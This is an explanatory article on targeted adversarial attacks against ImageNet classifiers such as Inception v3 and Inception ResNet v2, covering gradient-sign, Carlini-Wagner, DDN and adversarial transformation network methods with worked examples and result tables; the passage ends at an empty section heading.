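# Targeted adversarial attacks on Inception ResNet v2 and other large ImageNet classifiers

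## The classifiers, the attack and how its size is measured

A targeted adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes an image classifier give it a specific wrong label the attacker chose in advance. The classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. For example, adding a pattern too faint for most people to notice can make a classifier label a photograph of a dog "airplane". Researchers call the altered picture an *adversarial example* and the difference between it and the original a *perturbation*. Google released Inception ResNet v2 in 2016 as the most accurate classifier of its day, and it soon became a common test case for such attacks, as did its predecessor Inception v3.

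### ImageNet and Inception ResNet v2

Both networks sort pictures into the classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs arranged by the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the collection's size in August 2014 as 14,197,122 pictures under 21,841 headings. The yearly competition of that name used a smaller set, and "ImageNet classifier" nearly always means a network trained on that smaller set. Since 2012 it has had 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. The validation images are kept for testing, and attack experiments usually draw on them. No class includes another, so the list has 120 breeds of dog but no general "dog" class. The organisers added many of these breeds for 2012, when they replaced 90 classes to test finer distinctions.

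A classifier's top-1 error is the share of images for which its first choice is wrong, and its top-5 error is the share for which the correct label is not among its five highest-ranked. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning top-5 error in the ImageNet classification contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 with AlexNet, an early deep network, and then to 3.57% in 2015 with Microsoft's ResNet. A trained person gets about 5% wrong on the same task. The winning error was 2.25% in 2017, and the organisers retired the contest.

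Inception ResNet v2 combines two earlier designs, as its name suggests. Szegedy, Ioffe and colleagues (2016) described it in *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning*. Like AlexNet it is a convolutional network: it slides small filters over the picture, each filter computes a weighted sum over one patch at a time, and the resulting grid of numbers is the input to the next layer. An *inception block* runs several chains of filters side by side, with filters of different sizes, and joins their outputs. A *residual connection*, the idea behind ResNet, carries a block's input around the block and adds it to the block's output, so that

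output = input + s · F(input),

where F stands for the filters in the block. The block then only has to compute a correction to what it receives. The factor s is there for stability. Networks with more than about 1,000 filters tended to "die" early in training, with a late layer producing nothing but zeros, and Szegedy and colleagues cured this by shrinking the correction to between 0.1 and 0.3 of its size. The blocks work first on a grid of 35×35 positions, then on 17×17 and finally on 8×8, after which the network averages over the grid and computes a score for each class.

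The network most similar to Inception ResNet v2 is Inception v4, which came out in the same paper, needs about as much computation and begins with the same group of layers, but has no residual connections. Inception v3 is older and smaller. On single views of the validation images, the top-1 error was 21.2% for Inception v3, 20.0% for Inception v4 and 19.9% for Inception ResNet v2. (These figures accidentally leave out some 1,700 images, which makes all three about 0.3 points too low.) The residual connections made training much faster, while final accuracy seemed to depend mostly on the size of the network. An ensemble of three copies of Inception ResNet v2 and one Inception v4 reached a top-5 error of 3.08% on the competition's test set, lower than that of ResNet's winning entry. When Google released the trained network, Alemi (2016) wrote in *Improving Inception and Image Classification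 in TensorFlow* that it needed roughly twice the memory and computation of Inception v3. He illustrated the gain in accuracy with a photograph of a Siberian husky that Inception v3 had labelled an Alaskan malamute and the new network labelled correctly.

The network takes a 299×299-pixel image with three colour channels, according to Keras' *InceptionResNetV2* documentation. Each image therefore consists of 268,203 numbers, and an attacker may alter any of them.

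### From pixels to a label, and back

The last layer gives each of the 1,000 classes a score, its *logit*. A function with the name *softmax* then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Training the network requires a measure of how wrong it is on an image x with label y. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, J(x, y) = −log p(y | x), which is near zero when the network gives y a probability near 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

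Training computes how the loss would change with each of the network's weights and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the same calculus to compute how the loss would change with each pixel value. This is the gradient with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓJ. For Inception ResNet v2 it is a list of 268,203 numbers, each giving the direction and rate at which the loss changes when one value in the picture increases slightly. Computing the whole list takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

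Computing this gradient requires the network's weights, and an attack by someone who has them is a *white-box* attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, divided the remaining *black-box* cases into two kinds. In the first, the attacker can send pictures to the model and observe its outputs. In the second, the attacker cannot do this, so they prepare the picture on a different model, a *surrogate*, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the model under attack. The success rate of such transfers ranges from a few per cent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

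### What makes an attack targeted

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to picture x, and t for the label the attacker wants. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, put the targeted attack as a problem of optimisation:

find the x′ that minimises D(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = t,

where D is some measure of distance between pictures and x′ has to be a valid picture. For an untargeted attack the condition weakens to f(x′) ≠ f(x). Any wrong label will do. A common variant turns the problem round, fixes the largest change allowed and looks within that limit for the picture with the lowest loss J(x′, t).

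A targeted attack can never need a smaller change than the best untargeted one, because any picture that carries the target label also carries a wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, described the untargeted attack as a substitute that takes less computation than running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result. On ImageNet, the closest wrong class may be almost the same as the right one. Inception v3 labelled Alemi's husky a malamute without any attack. A network with a top-1 error near 20% also gets about a fifth of the pictures wrong before any attack, and these count as untargeted successes unless the experimenter removes them first. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) calls an attack that turns one breed of sled dog into another uninteresting. Turning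 a dog into an airplane is more significant because the error can't be explained by a fine distinction that the network hadn't quite learned.

The result still depends heavily on how the experimenter picks the target. If the picture shows a dog and the target is drawn at random from the other 999 classes, the target will be another breed about one time in eight. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio therefore aimed at the *least-likely class*, the label with the lowest probability on the clean picture. For a well-trained classifier, that label usually has nothing to do with what the picture shows. Carlini and Wagner reported results for a random target as the average case, and for the easiest and hardest target for each picture. For ImageNet they approximated the easiest and hardest targets with 100 randomly drawn classes, to save computation.

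### Three measures of size

Attackers measure a perturbation r = x′ − x in three main ways. Its L0 size is the number of values that differ from the original, though Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels, so a pixel with three altered channels counts once. Its L2 size is its Euclidean length, √(Σ rᵢ²). Its L∞ size is the largest single change, max |rᵢ|. An attack under an L∞ limit, written ε, may alter every value in the picture as long as none changes by more than ε. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the three measures matches human perception perfectly. For example, slightly brightening the whole picture produces a large L0 size but is nearly invisible.

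Papers state ε in different units, which often causes confusion. A colour channel in an ordinary image file takes a whole-number value from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is a *grey level*. Some papers give ε in grey levels. Others rescale the image to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of eight grey levels becomes ε = 8/255. The Keras version of Inception ResNet v2 expects values between −1 and 1, which makes every L2 and L∞ size twice as large as on the 0-to-1 scale.

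L2 sizes are hard to picture until one divides by the square root of the number of values, n:

average change per value = L2 / √n.

This is a root-mean-square average, so it gives large changes extra weight and never falls below the plain average. For a 299×299×3 picture, √n is about 518, so an L2 size of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, spread evenly, changes each value by 0.0019, or about half a grey level. A single value changing from 0 to 1 gives the same L2 size. Changing every value by one grey level gives an L2 size of about 2.

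### The first targeted examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) produced the first such pictures in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples". They wanted the smallest r for which x + r would get the target label, a problem too hard to solve exactly for a deep network. So they minimised a sum instead,

c · ‖r‖ + J(x + r, t), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1,

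in which the first term keeps the change small and the second pulls the label towards t. The constant c sets the balance between them, and a search over different values of c finds a small change that still reaches the target. For the minimisation they used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that combines the gradient with a running estimate of its curvature, and the attack has gone by that name since.

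On ImageNet, they attacked AlexNet. The paper shows randomly chosen pictures that the network had classified correctly, all of which it labelled "ostrich" after the attack. The average root-mean-square distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 1.7 grey levels. A comparison on handwritten digits shows that the direction of the change matters far more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but the digit classifier still got 51% of them right. It got none right when the digits were altered by perturbations of about 0.06 that the optimiser had built for it.

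L-BFGS is slow, and its results are fragile because it stops at the smallest change that works. Kurakin and colleagues noted in their competition report that rounding the pixel values back to whole numbers can be enough to undo the attack.

### Gradient-sign attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave up on the smallest change and asked for a fast one. Their *fast gradient sign method* computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss on the correct label:

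x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, the resulting step would raise it as much as any change within an L∞ limit of ε could, because every value would move by the full ε. A single step with an ε of 0.007, which is one grey level on GoogLeNet's input scale, changed the label that GoogLeNet, the first Inception network, gave to an ImageNet photograph.

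That version is untargeted. For a targeted one the attacker puts the chosen label into the loss and goes downhill, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) did in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)).

The iterative version takes many short steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient at each one:

x₀ = x,  xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, t)) ).

Clip keeps each value within ε of its value in the original picture and between 0 and 255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio changed each value by one grey level per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives ten steps for ε = 8 and twenty for ε = 16.

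A picture of only three values is enough to follow the procedure by hand. Let the values be x = (100, 150, 200) in grey levels, and let a toy classifier know two classes, dog and airplane. Suppose the dog logit exceeds the airplane logit by

g = 0.4x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.3x₃ − 53.5.

For this picture g is 1.5, and softmax gives dog a probability of 0.82 and airplane 0.18. The target is airplane, and the attacker may change each value by at most ε = 2. With two classes, the gradient of −log p(airplane) is the dog probability times the coefficients of g, which is 0.82 × (0.4, −0.3, 0.3), or about (0.33, −0.25, 0.25). Its signs are (+1, −1, +1). Subtracting them, with α = 1, gives (99, 151, 199). The gap g drops by 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1, to 0.5, and the airplane probability rises to 0.38. The signs stay the same, so a second step gives (98, 152, 198), where g is −0.5, airplane has a probability of 0.62,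 and the attack succeeds. A third step would move each value three levels from its original value, and Clip would return them to (98, 152, 198). The final perturbation (−2, +2, −2) has an L0 size of 3, an L∞ size of 2 grey levels and an L2 size of √12, about 3.5 grey levels.

In this toy case, one step of size 2 would have reached the same point, because g is linear and its gradient is constant. A deep network's gradient varies from point to point, so the attack takes short steps.

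It also means the starting point can matter. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran the attack repeatedly, starting each run at a random point within the ε limit. In the toy picture, a run might begin at (101, 149, 198). The first step then gives (100, 150, 197), Clip raises the third value back to 198, and two more steps lead to (98, 152, 198) as before. This attack is called *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. Kurakin and colleagues thought the name confusing, since clipping is itself a projection and PGD differs from the older iterative attack only in its random start. Mądry and colleagues ran the untargeted version from 100,000 starts on each of several test images. The runs ended at many different pictures, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would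 do much better than PGD. Their images were small (handwritten digits and 32×32 photographs), so the evidence for ImageNet is indirect.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* shows how much the extra steps add to an attack on a large network, an undefended Inception v3. Both attacks in the table target the least-likely class, ε is in grey levels, and the figures are the share of validation images that the network still classified correctly.

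| Attack | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Iterative | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Raising ε above two grey levels hardly helps the one-step attack, presumably because the gradient at the clean picture is a poor guide to how the classifier behaves further from it. The iterative attack keeps improving. The table counts every wrong label as a loss of accuracy, whether or not it was the target. Kurakin and colleagues are less precise about the target label, saying only that the iterative attack almost always reaches it with enough steps. The attacker fixes ε beforehand and the attack tends to use all of it, so these figures don't give the smallest change that would have been enough.

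## The smallest targeted changes that fool Inception v3

To find the smallest change that works, an attacker has to minimise its size instead of fixing a limit beforehand. Carlini and Wagner did this in 2016 for the L0, L2 and L∞ distances, and tested all three attacks on Inception v3. They started from the method of Szegedy and colleagues, which minimised the sum of one term for the size of the change and one for the label. They replaced the label term, the optimiser and the way of keeping pixel values in range.

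### The margin loss and the constant c

The new label term uses logits instead of probabilities. If z stands for the logits of the changed picture x′ and t for the target, it is

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, 0 ),

the margin by which the best other class leads the target. It shrinks as the target catches up and is zero once the target has the highest logit. The L2 attack minimises

‖r‖² + c · f(x + r), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

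The constant c now multiplies the label term, so a larger c puts more weight on reaching the target and less on staying close.

The toy classifier from the previous section can be solved exactly. It gave the picture (100, 150, 200) a dog logit 1.5 above the airplane logit. Adding one grey level to the first, second or third value changes this gap by 0.4, −0.3 or 0.3. The shortest change that closes the gap is therefore roughly (−1.8, +1.3, −1.3), with a length of 1.5 / √(0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²), or about 2.6 grey levels. If c is below about 8.8, the minimum of the sum lies short of the class boundary and the label stays "dog". For any larger c, the minimum lies exactly on the boundary, because f is zero beyond the boundary and going further only adds distance.

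In a real network, setting c too high makes the search end at a needlessly large change, because the first steps shrink the margin as fast as possible with almost no regard for distance. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1, and that above 1 it always worked but became less efficient. They therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that still produces the target label. This gave a change within 5% of the one from the best possible c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

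### Why cross-entropy did worse

Carlini and Wagner compared seven label terms on the digits. With random targets, both cross-entropy and the margin loss always succeeded, but the changes had a mean L2 size of 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the margin loss. One reason is that cross-entropy never reaches zero, so it keeps falling as the target's probability rises, even after the label has changed. In the toy picture with c = 100, the minimum of the sum with cross-entropy lies 5.2 grey levels from the original, twice as far as necessary, where airplane has a probability of 0.82. With the margin loss, the minimum stays 2.6 grey levels from the original.

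Their own explanation is that the target's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from the original picture to the adversarial one, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first and steep near the end. A value of c large enough for the search to make progress on the flat part is far too large on the steep part. They put the average gradient at about 2⁻²⁰ around the original picture and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, which is several hundred thousand times larger.

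This argument is convincing for another of the seven losses, which uses the target's probability directly. It fits cross-entropy less well because the logarithm undoes most of the flattening. The gradient of −log p(t) with respect to the target's logit has size 1 − p(t), which is close to 1 when the target is unlikely. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) gives two further reasons. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the distance term. In an untargeted attack, the correct class often starts with a probability very close to 1, so the loss begins near zero and then grows by several orders of magnitude, which makes it hard to choose a step size.

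### Keeping the picture valid

Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after each step can upset optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, since the picture is no longer where the optimiser left it. Carlini and Wagner instead write each value as

x′ᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and search over w, which can be any number. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ᵢ is always valid. They minimise the sum with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step sizes as it goes, and begin from several random points near the original to lower the risk of ending in a poor local minimum. The tanh step matters less than the choice of loss. On the digits, plain clipping did about as well with the margin loss (3.41 against 3.47).

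An image file also stores only whole grey levels, and rounding can undo such a small change. In the toy picture, (−1.8, +1.3, −1.3) rounds to (−2, +1, −1), which leaves the dog logit ahead by 0.1. Carlini and Wagner fix this with a greedy search that changes one value at a time. Here, raising the second value by one more level is enough, and the final change is 3 levels long instead of 2.6. The search never failed in their tests, and their success rates count only pictures that still fool the network after rounding. They fed these pictures straight to the network, so the changes didn't have to survive being printed or photographed.

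### The L0 and L∞ versions

The L0 size is a count, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner instead run the L2 attack repeatedly on fewer and fewer pixels. After each run, they estimate how much each pixel contributed by multiplying its change by the gradient of f at that pixel. They return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value, bar the attack from changing it again, and start the next run from the previous solution. The process ends when the L2 attack can no longer reach the target. The remaining set is minimal in the sense that the attack fails when the set loses one more pixel, but a different, smaller set may exist.

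The difficulty with L∞ is that only the largest change counts. Gradient descent shrinks that one, a neighbour becomes the largest, and the search swings back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every change above a threshold τ:

c · f(x + r) + Σᵢ max(|rᵢ| − τ, 0).

The threshold starts at 1. Whenever all the changes fit below it, it drops by a tenth and the attack runs again, until the attack fails. In both the L0 and L∞ attacks, c starts very low and doubles until the classifier outputs the target label.

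### The sizes on Inception v3

The ImageNet test used 1,000 pictures that Inception v3 had classified correctly and 100 random target classes. All three attacks succeeded every time. The table gives the mean size of their changes on the 0-to-1 scale, with conversions in brackets. L0 is the number of pixels changed, out of 89,401 in each picture. The L2 conversion is the root-mean-square change per value over all 268,203 values.

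| Measure | Untargeted | Average target | "Least likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 48 (0.05% of pixels) | 410 (0.5%) | 5,200 (5.8%) |
| L2 | 0.32 (0.16 grey levels) | 0.96 (0.47) | 2.22 (1.1) |
| L∞ | 0.004 (1.0 grey level) | 0.006 (1.5) | 0.01 (2.6) |

Values in an image file change only in whole grey levels, so an average change of 0.47 levels means that most values stay the same or that the changes are very uneven. If every altered value moved by exactly one level, an L2 size of 0.96 would correspond to about 60,000 altered values, or 22% of the values in the picture.

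In practice, the L2 attack concentrates its changes more than that. *EAD: Elastic-Net Attacks to Deep Neural Networks*, or *EAD* (2017), repeated the attack on Inception v3 with 100 pictures and nine random targets. The mean L2 size was 0.705, but the largest single change averaged 0.03, or nearly eight grey levels. An iterative gradient-sign attack in the same test kept the largest change to 0.01, a third as much, but its L2 size was 2.08, about three times as large.

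The heading "least likely" is ambiguous. Kurakin and colleagues had used the term for the label with the lowest probability on the clean picture. Carlini and Wagner's text describes the hardest of the sampled targets, and Rony and colleagues read the column that way when they repeated the protocol. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) ran the L2 attack on 100 pictures and found a mean size of 0.595 for random targets and 0.628 for the label with the lowest probability, only 6% more. This supports the second reading, because the jump from 0.96 to 2.22 is much easier to explain if 2.22 is the worst of 100 results for each picture.

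Gradient-sign attacks did far worse when they had to produce a chosen label. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε at which each attack worked. When any wrong label counted as success, the one-step and iterative versions both succeeded on every picture at a mean ε of 0.004, the same as the new L∞ attack. For an average target, the one-step attack succeeded in only 2% of cases, at a mean of 0.064 (16 grey levels), and it never succeeded for the hardest targets. The iterative attack succeeded for 99% of average targets at a mean of 0.01 and 98% of the hardest at 0.03. The gradient at the clean picture is evidently much less useful for reaching one chosen class than for reaching any wrong one.

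### Does flipping the lowest bit reach any label?

Carlini and Wagner write that their L∞ attack can give an image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes a colour value by one grey level, or 0.0039. This is hard to reconcile with the mean L∞ sizes they report. When colour values are whole grey levels, the smallest possible change is one level, so a mean of 1.5 levels for average targets implies that some images needed two or more. If none needed more than two, about half needed two. For the hardest targets, the mean is above two and a half levels. Bit-flipping is also more restrictive than a limit of one level, because it can only raise even values and lower odd ones.

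The means support the narrower claim that, for most pictures, a change of one level was enough to produce some wrong label. One level must also have been enough to produce a chosen label for some pairs of picture and target, though the table doesn't give the share. In their introduction, Carlini and Wagner call the lowest-bit result "one extreme example" and mention only incorrect classification, which fits the figures better.

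### What a found minimum proves

A successful attack finds a picture that the network gives the target label, but the search may have missed one closer to the original. The means above are therefore upper bounds on the mean smallest change. If an attack needs larger changes on another network, that network may be more resistant, or the search may have worked less well.

Measuring the error requires a case where the true minimum is known. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They passed the result of the Carlini-Wagner attack to Reluplex, a program that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that there is none. They repeated this with smaller distances to close in on the true minimum. For L∞, the program finished in 38 of 90 cases. The true minimum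 averaged 0.038 and the attack's result 0.042, with an average gap of about 12%.

In many cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller. Gradient descent had found only a local minimum, and in the most extreme cases it had initially moved away from the closest adversarial example. Starting from random points nearby hardly helped, but a small step towards the true minimum led the search straight to it. The attack's typical error is reassuring, but it was measured only on a tiny network. Exact proofs at the time could handle a few hundred neurons at most, so nobody could run the same check on Inception v3.

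*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* tried to approach the minimum on Inception v3 from below. If the gap between the correct logit and the target's can shrink by at most L per unit of distance, then no change smaller than

(gap at the original picture) / L

can reach the target. For the toy classifier this gives the exact answer, 1.5 / 0.58 = 2.6. For a deep network, L is the steepest slope anywhere near the picture. The paper estimates it from gradients at about half a million random points, using a statistical model of how maxima behave.

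The estimated lower bound for random targets averaged 0.466, compared with 0.595 for the changes the attack found. If the estimate were a true lower bound, the attack's changes would be at most 28% larger than the minimum on average. But on 23% of the pictures, the estimate was larger than a change that had already succeeded, which is impossible for a true lower bound. The estimates therefore make it plausible, but don't prove, that the attack was close to optimal.

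### Faster attacks and smaller figures

The attack's main drawback was the amount of computation it needed. For each picture it tried up to nine values of c, with as many as 10,000 steps for each value. Rony and colleagues removed c in an attack they called DDN, for "decoupled direction and norm". Each step moves the picture a set distance along the gradient, then rescales the whole perturbation to a chosen L2 length. If the picture already has the target label, the next length is 5% shorter; otherwise it is 5% longer. The picture so crosses back and forth over the decision boundary while the attack improves the direction of the perturbation.

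In untargeted attacks on the same Inception v3 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the Carlini-Wagner attack took over 35 hours and made changes with a mean L2 size of 0.47. DDN with 100 steps took ten minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time, with a mean size of 0.38. With 1,000 steps, it always succeeded and the mean fell to 0.36.

The targeted comparison is less clear because Rony and colleagues copied the Carlini-Wagner figures from the original paper. The table lists those figures alongside the other mean L2 sizes on Inception v3.

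| Attack and source | Random target | Hardest of 100 | Lowest-probability label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, Carlini and Wagner | 0.96 | 2.22 | – |
| Carlini-Wagner, *EAD* | 0.705 | – | – |
| Carlini-Wagner, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* | 0.595 | – | 0.628 |
| DDN with 1,000 steps, Rony and colleagues | 0.84 | 1.22 | – |

For random targets, two reruns of the older attack produced smaller means than DDN did. They used only 1,000 steps per value of c, so a longer search can't be the reason. The pictures differed, and the trained copies of the network may have differed too. An improvement from 0.96 to 0.84 is well within that variation, so it is weak evidence of which attack is better. The drop from 2.22 to 1.22 is harder to attribute to such differences. Taking the worst of 100 results selects the targets on which a search went badly, so a more reliable search should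 lower this figure most.

*EAD* added a penalty on the L1 size, the sum of the absolute changes, which favours altering few values. On Inception v3 this cut the mean L1 size from 232 to 41, but it more than doubled the L2 size, to 1.6, and raised the largest single change to 0.29, or about 75 grey levels. Such large changes may not be necessary. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited the L1 size and also capped each single change. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, a cap of eight grey levels lowered one attack's success rate only from 89.7% to 88.8%. The cap has to be applied during the search, because clipping finished perturbations instead lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points.

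For L0, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the pixel-by-pixel elimination with a smooth count,

Σᵢ rᵢ² / (rᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so the sum is close to the number of sizeable changes and has a gradient. After each step, the attack sets the smallest changes to zero, using a threshold that rises while the picture is adversarial and falls while it isn't. The attack keeps the margin loss but doesn't need to search for c. In tests by Cinà and colleagues on digits, small photographs and ImageNet, it found smaller changes in less time than other sparse attacks. It is untargeted and counts colour values instead of whole pixels, so these results don't replace the figures of 48, 410 and 5,200 pixels for Inception v3.

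Later work has mostly looked for the smallest untargeted changes, often on networks trained to resist attack. The choice of wrong label still affects how large a change is needed. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) introduced FMN, which rivals earlier attacks with far fewer passes through the network. In one of its examples, most attacks made the network label a ship as an airplane, while FMN found a much smaller change that made it label the ship as a dog. Faulty code also inflates the sizes found. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 attack implementations and found that only a few beat the rest, and that programming problems kept many from finding better solutions or from running at all.

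Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, therefore combine several attacks and keep the smallest change that any of them finds for each picture. They choose a separate combination for each measure of size. DDN and FMN were both candidates for the L2 combination, but neither was chosen. Some runs aim at each of the nine most probable wrong labels in turn, though any wrong label counts as success. The largest L2 combination uses 12,000 forward and backward passes per picture. In Rony and colleagues' test, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed about 21,000 gradients, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass. On five ImageNet networks that were not used to choose it, the largest L2 combination caused 98.4% to 99.6% of the loss of accuracy that the full set of attacks caused, added up over all L2 sizes. These percentages compare the combination only with the full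 set, so they would not reveal a smaller change that every attack in the set missed.

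## A network trained to attack Inception ResNet v2

The attacks described so far start from scratch on each picture, using new gradients from the classifier. Baluja and Fischer instead trained a second neural network, an *adversarial transformation network* (ATN), to turn any picture into a version that the classifier gives one fixed target label. Training an ATN requires the classifier's weights, but the trained ATN can then produce an adversarial example in a single forward pass, without gradients or the classifier. Researchers in artistic style transfer had recently done the same, replacing a slow optimisation on each picture with a trained network.

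### The joint loss and the reranking function

Let g(x) be the picture that the ATN makes from x. Let y be the classifier's 1,000 probabilities for x, and y′ its probabilities for g(x). Training adjusts the ATN's weights to minimise

β · L2(g(x), x) + L2(y′, r(y, t)),

added up over the training pictures. The first term keeps the new picture close to the original. The second pulls the classifier's output towards r(y, t), the probabilities that the attacker would like it to give. The weight β sets the balance, as c does in the Carlini-Wagner attack, except that one value of β has to serve every picture. The classifier's own weights stay fixed, and the gradient passes back through them to the ATN. The loss makes no use of the correct label, so unlabelled pictures are enough.

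The simplest choice for r is a probability of 1 for the target and 0 for everything else. Baluja and Fischer instead used a *reranking function*, which puts the target first and keeps the other classes in their original order. It replaces the target's probability with α times the highest probability, where α is greater than 1, and then divides every entry by the new total. Suppose the classifier gives dog 0.7, wolf 0.2 and airplane 0.1, the target is airplane, and α is 1.5. The airplane entry becomes 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 and the total becomes 1.95, so the new probabilities are about 0.36 for dog, 0.10 for wolf and 0.54 for airplane. Airplane is now the most probable class, and dog is still 3.5 times as probable as wolf. Keeping most of the classifier's output as it was should mean that the picture needs less alteration.

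With α = 1.5, the target's entry never exceeds 0.6. It reaches that value when the classifier gives its original label a probability of 1, because the entries 1 and 1.5 are then scaled to 0.4 and 0.6. Once the target has this lead, raising its probability further increases the loss, whereas it would still lower the cross-entropy. On handwritten digits, the original label came second in 92% to 98% of successful attacks, as intended. For ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer report only how often the target came first.

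### Adding a perturbation or redrawing the picture

One kind of ATN computes a perturbation G(x) and adds it to the picture:

g(x) = tanh(x + G(x)).

As in the Carlini-Wagner attack, the tanh keeps every value in the valid range, here −1 to 1. If the ATN's weights start small, G starts near zero, which makes small perturbations easy to learn.

The other kind of network regenerates the whole picture. Baluja and Fischer call this *adversarial autoencoding*, after the autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The attacking network shrinks the picture to a coarser grid and then enlarges it. This loses some fine detail, so the output would differ from the original even if the network weren't trained to attack.

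### Twenty networks, four targets

In the ImageNet test, Baluja and Fischer attacked Inception ResNet v2 with five ATN designs, three that redraw the picture and two that add a perturbation to it. For each design they trained four ATNs, one each for the targets binoculars, soccer ball, volcano and zebra. Each of the 20 ATNs trained for 6,400 steps of 20 pictures, which covers about a tenth of the ImageNet training set. They then passed 1,000 validation pictures through each ATN. The table gives the share of the resulting pictures that Inception ResNet v2 labelled as the target.

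| Task | ATN design | Weights | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | IR2-Base-Deconv | 3.4 million | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
| Adding | IR2-Conv-FC | 233.7 million | 79.9% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 85.6% |
| Redrawing | IR2-Base-Deconv | 3.4 million | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Redrawing | IR2-Resize-Conv | 3.8 million | 69.8% | 61.4% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
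| Redrawing | IR2-Conv-Deconv | 12.8 million | 56.6% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 79.1% |

Baluja and Fischer conclude that redrawing the image works better than adding a perturbation. The best evidence comes from IR2-Base-Deconv, whose first layers are copied from the classifier. It was the only design they used for both tasks, and it did better at redrawing for all four targets. The other designs make the conclusion less certain. Excluding the volcano target, IR2-Conv-FC averaged 81% when adding a perturbation, while two of the three redrawing designs averaged about 70%.

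The volcano results are odd because redrawing reached that label in 87% to 91% of cases, so the classifier isn't generally resistant to attacks that target it. Volcano was also the only target that Baluja and Fischer used when they chose α, β and the learning rate. About one in 1,000 random validation pictures shows a volcano, so 0.0% and 0.2% are roughly what the classifier would produce without any attack. The two failed networks may have trained badly, which is hard to check because there was only one network for each entry in the table. Alternatively, volcano may need a larger change than the other targets. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that some target classes require much larger perturbations than others. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing the sizes of the changes.

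Training an ATN took hours, compared with weeks for the classifier. It used 128,000 pictures, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. In the test by Rony and colleagues, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed about 21,000 such passes for one picture. Training an ATN therefore takes about as many passes as attacking six pictures with Carlini-Wagner, or 12,800 with a ten-step gradient-sign attack. The attacker must train a separate ATN for each target.

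### Corner patterns, a ghostly ball and altered texture

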